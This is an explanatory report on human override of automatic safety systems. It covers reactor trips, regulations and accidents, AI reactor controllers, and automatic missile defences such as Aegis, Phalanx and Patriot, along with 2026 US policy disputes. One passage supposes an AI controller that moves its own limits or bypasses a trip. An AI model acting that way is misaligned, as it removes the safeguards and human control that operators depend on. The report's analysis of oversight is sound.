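A two-of-four system reduces both errors, especially the more dangerous one. It also lets technicians take a channel out for testing, which leaves a two-of-three system. But if one in 20 of a channel's misses came from a fault shared by all four, the system would miss about 0.05% of necessary trips, more than a hundred times the figure in the table.

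Operators can also trip the reactor from the control room, so the rule for shutting down is "machine OR human", the manual backup described earlier. They have no time to veto an automatic trip, because nobody can stop the rods once the magnets release them. The operators are therefore on the loop for the running reactor but not for an automatic trip.

| Action | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | The protection system or an operator, either alone |
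| Stop a trip once the rods are falling | Not possible |
| Reset the breakers after a trip | Operators, once the trip signal has cleared |
| Withdraw the rods and raise power | Operators, while the readings stay within limits |

The reactor can shut down without human approval, but restarting it requires the staff's approval. They first look for the cause of the trip and check that the safety equipment worked. They then reset the breakers and withdraw the rods in stages.

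After a trip, other systems still have to cool the reactor to keep it safe, sometimes for days, because the fragments of split atoms go on producing heat. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and still around 1% several hours later. In a large reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, that is about 180 megawatts falling to 30. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed, but the plant later lost its cooling.

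### The rules for protection systems

The US rules for these systems come from the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the commission adopted in 1971. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over its regulatory work. The criteria form Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, and were still there in August 2026 according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*, a copy on a website that republishes federal rules. Four of them govern the protection system:

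- *Criterion 20* requires the system to start the necessary safety equipment automatically, both for expected disturbances and for accidents.
- *Criterion 21* requires it to keep working after any single failure, and to allow testing while the reactor runs.
- *Criterion 22* requires the channels to be independent enough that fire, earthquakes, maintenance or an accident will not defeat them all. Designers should use different kinds of equipment or measurement where practical.
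- *Criterion 23* requires the system to fail into a safe state, or another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable, if it loses power, becomes disconnected or meets conditions such as extreme heat.

Engineers can apply the single-failure test without estimating how often parts fail. Lecturers at MIT's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering explained in 2006 that regulators use it to obtain high reliability "without quantifying it", and that looking for the worst possible failure also helps engineers understand the system. The test's weakness is that it considers failures one at a time, but a shared defect can disable several parts at once.

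Standard 603 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which the NRC endorsed in its *Criteria for Safety Systems*, gives more detailed rules. It covers both what the system must do by itself and what people may do to it.

Operators must be able to start each automatic protective action by hand from the control room. The manual controls should need few steps and depend on as little equipment as possible, so that a fault in the automatic logic is less likely to disable them too.

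Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion, even if the reading briefly returns within its limit, so that the rods are not left half inserted or a valve half open. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. The standard still allows operators to intervene deliberately before the action finishes.

A *bypass* stops part of the system from acting. An *operating bypass* is used when a particular trip is unnecessary or would prevent normal work. For example, a trip on low pressure would prevent a cold reactor from starting, because its pressure is always low. If conditions change and the bypass is no longer acceptable, the system must remove it, restore the earlier conditions or start the protective action. A *maintenance bypass* takes equipment out of service for testing or repair, and the rest of the system must still be able to protect the reactor.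 The control room must show which protective functions staff have bypassed.

### When an operator's action counts

Designers sometimes want to rely on an operator instead of an automatic device, perhaps to switch to another water supply an hour after a pipe breaks. Regulators accept this only if the designers can show that the operator will have enough time:

time required + safety margin ≤ time available

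Designers calculate the time available from how the accident would develop. They work out the time required much as they would for a veto window, usually by timing several crews as they work through the accident in a simulator. Suppose the core would begin to overheat after 50 minutes and the slowest crew took 22. That leaves a margin of 28 minutes for problems the simulation left out, such as a jammed door or a missing colleague. Reviewers also check whether the crew would have working instruments, clear instructions and a safe route to any equipment outside the control room.

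Several countries, including Germany, Sweden and Finland, add a fixed rule that designers may not rely on operators during roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. British regulators use a similar figure as guidance. The NRC has tended to judge operator actions case by case, scrutinizing them more closely when operators have little time to spare.

Under a 30-minute rule, operators may act at once, but the plant has to be safe if they do nothing for half an hour. In the loss formula, the designers set the response rate *r* to zero for that period and check that the default is still acceptable. The rule is crude, since a simple action may be reliable after ten minutes and a complicated one still unreliable after forty. However, it prevents designers from saving money on equipment by assuming that the crew will be exceptionally fast.

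### Salem, 1983

Operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey relied on the manual backup twice in four days. On 25 February 1983, while they were starting up Unit 1, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators saw that the reactor was still running and tripped it by hand, about 30 seconds after the automatic signal according to the NRC, or nearer 25 in some other accounts. The reactor was at only about 12% of full power, and the delay did no damage.

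Investigators found in the records that the automatic trip had also failed on 22 February. The operators had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed the failure and the plant restarted with the same faulty breakers.

The sensors and the logic had worked on both days. The fault was in the devices that were supposed to open the breakers when their coils lost current. Wear and poor maintenance had made them stick. Both breakers had the same kind of device and had been just as poorly maintained, so having two of them did not help.

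The fail-safe mechanism had jammed, but the manual trip worked because it used a second coil, which opened the breaker when it received current. If the operators' switch had only cut the current to the jammed mechanism, it would have failed too. The manual control was useful because it worked differently from the automatic one, as Criterion 22 recommends.

The NRC then required the owners of reactors with similar breakers to connect the automatic signal to the second coil as well. It also asked them to improve maintenance and to review every unplanned trip before restarting the reactor, to establish whether the equipment had worked. Under a 30-minute rule, designers could not have counted on the operators' quick response at Salem.

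### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the automatic equipment worked, but people turned most of it down. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and, about eight seconds into the accident, the reactor automatically shut down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room lamp that appeared to show the valve had closed indicated only that the electrical signal holding it open had ended.

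After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators could read the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, but not in the core. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the reading rose while the reactor emptied. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes of the start of the accident, they had stopped one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its capacity.

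More than two hours passed before anyone isolated the stuck valve, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

The commission put only part of the blame on the crew. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a similar valve had stuck open and operators had also cut back the emergency water too early. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

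A rule that protective actions must run to completion would not have stopped the crew, because such rules allow operators to intervene deliberately, as the crew did. Forbidding all intervention would also be risky, because pumping in cold water at high pressure for too long can damage a plant. The NRC instead let operators of reactors of this kind cut back the emergency water, but only on evidence that the emergency was under control. In general, the pumps had to have run for 20 minutes, and the water in the reactor had to be at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point.

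### Chernobyl, 1986

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the staff of Unit 4 disabled protections before anything had gone wrong. On 25 and 26 April 1986, they were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They isolated the emergency cooling system. They also blocked the trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed.

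The power then fell far below the level planned for the test, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. Plant rules required them to shut the reactor down if the rods still in the core amounted to fewer than 15. Later calculations put the figure at about eight. No automatic shutdown enforced this limit, and the control room had no continuous display of the number.

At 01:23:40 on 26 April, about half a minute after the test began, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. As the rods moved down, the graphite displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons in the bottom of the core, and for a few seconds this increased the power there. The reactor was already unstable because its power rose as its cooling water turned to steam. It exploded within seconds, before the rods could finish their descent,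 which would have taken about 18 seconds.

The first international report, in 1986, relied on Soviet information and mainly blamed the operators. INSAG-7 (1992), a second report by the same advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor safety practice throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It found that some of the bypasses had broken no rules and that isolating the emergency cooling had not caused the explosion. The blocked turbine trip also might not have saved the reactor, since it would have sent the same rods into the same core slightly earlier.

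The bypasses still show how an override can be used too early. The staff bypassed the turbine trip while the plant was calm, and the bypass stayed in place after conditions became dangerous. IEEE 603 addresses this by requiring operating bypasses to end automatically when conditions make them unsuitable. The lack of an automatic trip for too few control rods was probably more important, because it left people as the only barrier against a condition they could not easily see.

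Every argument for tripping by default depends on a trip making the reactor safer, but under rare conditions, inserting this reactor's rods briefly made it less safe. Soviet engineers later modified the rods and made them enter faster.

### Needless trips and limits on overriding

A needless trip does some harm, though far less than a meltdown. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts would lose about $1.2 million in sales during a one-day shutdown if electricity sold for $50 per megawatt-hour. The trip also suddenly takes a large supply of electricity off the grid, stresses hot metal parts and makes the plant rely on its equipment for removing heat. The Three Mile Island accident began with an ordinary disturbance of this kind.

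US reactors tripped several times a year on average in the early 1980s and now trip less than once a year, largely because owners fixed the faults that set off trips. The NRC steps up its inspections of a reactor that has more than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. This threshold could make an operator hesitate to trip the reactor by hand. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, avoided this problem in one of its main indicators by counting only automatic trips.

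If operators could cancel a trip, they could prevent some needless ones, but they would have to be right almost every time to make the plant safer. Suppose they received 1,000 trip signals, ten of them genuine, and cancelled all 990 false ones but also one genuine one. They would be right 99.9% of the time, but using the earlier illustrative figures, they would prevent 990 units of harm and cause 10,000.

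Reactor rules make it easier for staff to shut a reactor down than to override its protections. An operator can shut it down at any time on suspicion alone, but staff must meet certain conditions, get permission, or both before they bypass a protection, stop emergency cooling or restart the reactor. These limits guard against the sort of mistake made at Three Mile Island, where operators made a correction that looked sensible but removed the safeguard that was working.

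The limits cannot be absolute, because nobody can write rules for every emergency. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), allows staff at new types of plant to break their licence conditions when they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate option within the rules. A senior operator, or the equivalent at plants without one, must approve the action first, so the override is itself under human-in-the-loop control.

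### Plants that need no operator

Newer designs reduce the need for emergency pumps and quick decisions by using *passive safety*, which relies on gravity, natural circulation and the properties of materials. The AP1000, a large reactor from the American company Westinghouse, can cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without an operator or an outside power supply. Some of its valves still have to open, but stored energy can move them.

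On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested a more extreme version. They disabled the relevant trips on a small experimental reactor, EBR-II, and switched off its main cooling pumps at full power. The core expanded as it heated up, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died away. The reactor was undamaged. The Chernobyl accident happened 23 days later, also during a test with protections disabled, but in a reactor whose physics made a disturbance worse.

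The NRC has now written this difference into the staffing rules of Part 53, its new alternative to the older rules for licensing reactors. The NRC published Part 53 on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum (2026), a policy institute. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants under Part 53 into *interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities*, which need people to help control an accident, and *self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, which do not.

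To count as self-reliant, a plant has to pass five tests, which the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out. In summary:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety limits without relying on human action.
2. An analysis of its risks confirms this.
3. The designers have not assigned any necessary safety function to a person.
4. Credible human errors, whether wrong actions or omissions, cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not create a need for manual operation.
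5. The backup layers of protection do not depend on any important human action.

The fourth test is whether the plant stays safe when its operators do the wrong thing, as well as when they do nothing. Three Mile Island would have failed it, because operators could defeat the emergency cooling with a few control movements.

A member of the public suggested that "digital software/controls" should count as a way to pass the fourth test. The NRC (2026) refused in its reply to comments on the rule, because it wanted very robust protection, such as inherent features of the design or specially engineered barriers. An applicant therefore cannot qualify just by adding a program that watches the operators. The NRC relaxed the fifth test after another comment. An earlier draft could have meant that every layer of protection had to be independent of people, which might have discouraged designers from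 letting operators help at all.

Passing the tests changes who may run the plant. Operators of existing US power reactors hold individual licences, and the rules set a minimum number for each shift. Part 53 lets applicants propose their own numbers, subject to NRC approval. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, a *general licence* covers anyone who holds an operating job at a self-reliant plant and meets the conditions. Operators still have to pass the plant's examination under a training programme approved by the NRC, and the NRC can suspend them individually. It justified the lighter supervision by citing these operators' "minimal safety impact".

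Under the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, even self-reliant plants need enough staff to monitor a fuelled reactor continually, with someone responsible for it at all times. In both classes of plant, operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working, and the plant must automatically show which safety systems staff have bypassed.

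Part 53 is less strict about requiring a human veto during normal operation. A plant may automatically raise or lower its output in response to an outside signal, such as one from the grid. According to the eCFR, either an operator, an automatic control system or a protective device with extra-cautious limits must be able to refuse an unsafe request immediately.

### Remote operation and AI

During the Part 53 consultation, the NRC stated that nothing in the rule required an operator's plants to be in the same place, provided that one company held the licences. In principle, then, the NRC could allow a company to run reactors at several distant sites from one control centre without changing the rule. So far, every operator licensed for several reactors has worked at a single site.

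The NRC wants to go further for *microreactors*, which typically produce up to about 20 megawatts of electricity and could serve mines, military bases or remote towns. On 1 May 2026 it proposed a separate framework, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. According to the agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. In *Part 57*, the blogger Jack Devanney interprets the proposal as allowing a plant with nobody on site if the NRC approves.

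| | Older rules | Part 53, self-reliant plant | Part 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since 29 April 2026 | Proposed on 1 May 2026 |
| Operators per shift | Fixed minimum | Plant's own plan, with NRC approval | Requirements adjusted for a smaller operator role |
| Where operators work | At the controls | Anywhere from which they can start an immediate shutdown | Off site, or autonomous operation, if the NRC agrees |

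An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version of Part 57. On 28 October, Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different, narrower rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then. The NRC is also revising its older rules, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reports a 553-page proposal published in the summer.

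There is no commercial experience to draw on yet. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* reported in spring 2026 that no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in the world. The NRC is still working out how to review such plants. Its *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists an April report on remote operation and a May report on autonomous operation. A third report, on how to divide tasks between people and machines, still had no publication date in late August.

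A broken connection matters less for a remote stop button than for most remote controls, because the protection system on site can still trip the reactor. An intruder who sends a false shutdown command cuts off the electricity, which could be serious for a hospital or an Arctic town but does not damage the core. Commands to raise power or bypass a protection are more dangerous, so a designer could require someone on site to confirm them or make them impossible to send remotely.

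The NRC also warns that members of a small, isolated crew may be reluctant to challenge one another, and suggests that outsiders could observe them by video. It proposes to limit the working hours of people who operate safety equipment from a remote station, because the existing limits were written for people who work at the plant. But a company could design its own programme for fatigue, drugs and alcohol if the reactor stayed within the NRC's radiation limit without operator action, or if no credible human error could make it exceed that limit.

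AI has so far played a small part in running reactors. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that current automation mainly performs basic functions and supports decisions, for example by looking for anomalies and managing alarms. AI has controlled reactors mostly in simulations. In 2025, for instance, researchers at the University of Michigan trained a program to turn the control drums of a simulated microreactor, and it followed requested changes in power about as well as, or better than, a conventional controller. *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a survey by Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, covers planned designs that would run with little or no human involvement.

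Mascherona and colleagues expect people to remain in or on the loop, and consider the transfer of control between person and machine a main hazard. The machine might signal for help too late, or the person might take over without understanding what the reactor is doing. A person might also keep control during a phase that only the machine can handle safely. In their example, from Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, staff did not properly finish switching control-rod operation from automatic to manual, and the power rose too high within about 40 seconds. That incident involved conventional automation. The paper analyses possible hazards and does not report a trial of AI.

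A trip avoids much of this problem because nobody has to be ready to take over. If an AI controller fails or meets conditions outside its training, the plant can drop the control rods instead of handing a changing reactor to a surprised operator. This works only if the protection system is separate from the controller, which US design criterion 24 already requires. With that separation, an AI program that adjusts power within fixed limits can make mistakes that reduce electricity output, but one that can also move the limits or bypass a trip could repeat the errors made at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

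## Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

Navies and armies have set some defensive weapons to fire at an incoming missile unless a person intervenes, the same default used for reactor trips. A needless reactor trip costs money and strains equipment, whereas a weapon that fires by mistake can bring down an aircraft full of people. Militaries accepted that risk because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can approve each shot.

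### The missile clock

A *sea-skimming* missile flies a few metres above the water, and the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its journey. If the radar is *a* metres above the sea and the missile is *b* metres above the sea, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance of about 4.1(√*a* + √*b*) kilometres. For a radar at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 25 kilometres.

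A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers the 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. One travelling at 850 metres per second takes 29 seconds. The crew has less time than that to act, because its interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and should hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, it needs about 6 seconds of flight.

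| Seconds after the missile comes into view | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 83 | 29 |
| Last launch that can hit it 5 km out | 60 | 17 |
| Last launch that leaves time for a second try | 48 | None |

The bottom row assumes that the crew needs 3 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed. To have time for a second shot at the faster missile, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor almost 2 seconds before the target appeared, so it has to fire two at once or rely on a single shot.

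Suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to establish a track, and an officer takes 10 seconds to understand it and 5 to decide and press a button. Those 20 seconds are within the warning time for the slower missile but not for the faster one. An aircraft overhead that is connected to the ship can lengthen the warning, because its own radar can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon.

The time available for each decision depends on the number of incoming weapons as well as their speed. Eight of the slower missiles arriving together leave about 7 seconds for each decision. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres, which is plenty of time to judge one drone. If a hundred arrive together, a crew that approves each shot separately has 5 seconds per drone. Militaries call an attack meant to overwhelm the defence in this way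 a *saturation attack*.

### Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot

*Aegis* is the system of radars, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Published accounts use different names for its modes but describe the same range. At one end, an operator orders each engagement. In the middle, the computer prepares the engagement and a person approves it. At the other end, the system fires by itself at any track that matches rules the crew has entered in advance, called *doctrine statements*. A rule might cover any object below a certain height, above a certain speed, heading for the ship and not identified as friendly. The captain approves the statements and decides when to activate them.

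Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars that serves as a ship's last defence. It can search for a target, track it, fire and check whether it has hit without human action. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a slower missile can cross in 5 seconds and a faster one in less than 2. The gun selects targets by their movement, such as whether they are approaching fast enough and on a course that could hit the ship, and does not check for a friendly identification signal. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx in the Red Sea to destroy a missile that had come within about a mile.

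Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A small crew in a control vehicle operates one radar and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an engagement and the crew must approve it. In automatic mode, the computer fires interceptors at targets that meet its criteria unless the crew intervenes. Crews have typically reserved automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond.

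| System | Who chooses automatic fire | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The captain, or an officer acting for the captain | One engagement, or all launches by turning a fire-inhibit switch |
| Phalanx | The captain, or an officer acting for the captain | The gun, but not the bullets already in the air |
| Patriot | The battery's crew, under orders from higher headquarters | One engagement or all firing, and in some cases a missile in flight |

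US air-defence orders distinguish between two kinds of stop. "Cease fire" ends new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight or turn them away if the equipment allows.

The doctrine statements in Aegis are an example of Baum and Laux's anticipatory correction, and against very fast missiles they may be the only control that has any effect. A poor rule can then make the system fire at the wrong target before anyone can react. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released *chaff*, strips of reflective material that confuse a missile's radar. The gun fired at the chaff and a few rounds struck the Missouri, but nobody died.

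### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq and killed three people.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They saw a symbol for an incoming missile, queried the target for a friendly identification signal and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

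The board found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on recognising false alarms. The launch needed the crew's approval, but they could check only the output of the system that had made the mistake and an identification signal that was missing.

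The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot radar. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody.

On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its system had displayed as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were on standby and could not fire when the missile track appeared. Headquarters told the battery to bring them to "ready", meaning that they should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. Standby had in effect been the only control preventing a launch, but the people who lifted it thought there was another.

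The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer misidentified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, making almost a third of the total false. The board recommended more involvement by operators, better identification equipment and a shared picture of the airspace.

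### When people made the decision

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf, less than fourteen months apart, support opposite conclusions about automatic fire. The first came on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, the crew didn't recognise the attack in time, and 37 sailors died. Automatic fire is meant to prevent this kind of missed activation.

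On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and several of them reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The captain, William Rogers, authorised the missile launch. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty attributed the crew's errors largely to stress and to their unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected.

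Automatic fire might not have caused the same accident. A doctrine statement limited to fast objects just above the water would not have matched an airliner above 12,000 feet, though one as broad as Patriot's criteria in 2003 might have. Requiring human approval did not protect the people on Flight 655, because those who gave it believed something that their own equipment contradicted.

In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew made a similar mistake near Tehran and shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved its launcher without realigning it, so the radar showed the airliner coming from the wrong direction. The operator could not reach the command centre because a radio link failed, and fired without the required permission. Only procedure required that permission, so the operator was still able to fire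 without it.

Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The two systems do similar work, but the Army and Navy governed them differently. The Army relied on automatic operation and trained its crews to trust it. The Navy normally had people decide when to fire, used automatic fire when the threat required it, and gave the captain and crew more say in setting the rules. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training affect how much its people over-rely on a machine, even when the technology is similar.

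The comparison is plausible but rests on very few accidents. The services also differ, since a ship's captain has a large staff and several kinds of sensor, while a Patriot crew may have only one radar. In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile over the Red Sea and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's approach makes crews less dependent on the automatic mode, but it leaves them exposed to the pressures that misled the crew of the Vincennes.

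### The Pentagon's three categories

US policy on such weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
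|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks one target or a specific group | Depends on the weapon, which may be beyond recall |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and end an engagement |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Nothing, unless the designers provide for it |

Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, roughly matches the first category to "in the loop" and treats the second as closest to "on the loop". The match is imperfect because the directive's requirement for human control applies to choosing the target rather than to firing. A homing missile that finds its target after launch is still semi-autonomous if an operator selected that target and the procedures make it likely that the missile will find no other.

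An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the definition does not make clear whether the brigade or the drones selected those targets.

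The same weapon can be human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop depending on how its owner uses it. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. In that case, the approval requirement depends on settings and procedure, and the owner could remove it without building a new drone.

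All weapons under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", but attaches several requirements:

- Realistic testing, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures.
- Controls that show operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.
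- Engagements that stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the weapon cannot keep to them, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Lawful use by the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

The third requirement changes the default. An autonomous weapon may fire without approval inside its limits, but outside them it does not fire if its request goes unanswered.

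None of this requires a person to be in the loop. Written before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't use it either. Yet in the summer of 2026 a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe how the armed forces have behaved, but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

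The United States told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that it had deliberately left the standard flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable when one rule has to cover both Phalanx and a drone hunting for vehicles, but it also makes a breach hard to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

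The main check on autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they target equipment rather than people. The exemption reflects how little time there is to respond to incoming missiles, but the restriction to equipment protects people less than it appears to, because a system can misidentify its target. In 2003, Patriot's computers, which were also meant to target equipment, mistook crewed aircraft for missiles.

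A supervised weapon need not let its operator veto the first shot. A Department of Defense directive requires that operators be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after some damage has occurred. It also says that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which implies that failing to engage a target can be harmful too.

### The American dispute of 2026

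On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

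The dispute was partly about who may hold a veto, because Anthropic's contract terms would have let a supplier rule out a use that military commanders wanted and the law allowed. On 5 June President Donald Trump rejected that arrangement in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum places responsibility with commanders and the heads of agencies. It also calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so having a person on the loop satisfies the definition.

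The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule. By early December there was no sign of a published replacement, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest whose contents are publicly known.

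Congress was working on its own rules at the same time. The advocacy group behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked lawmakers to give members of the armed forces "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a looser standard in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft endorses wider use of autonomy but would require that:

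- people can supervise a weapon, intervene and end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the system records which targets it selected and why
- the Pentagon keeps a database of failures and near misses.

The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban any use of lethal force that does not involve "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that this would turn the directive's central phrase into law without defining it. The budget request for the office that would test the weapons is also two-thirds smaller than before.

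Much of the draft follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require staff to monitor autonomous weapons consistently, but it exempts supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks, much as the directive exempts them from senior review. It would also allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would take effect unless one of them objected within 30 days.

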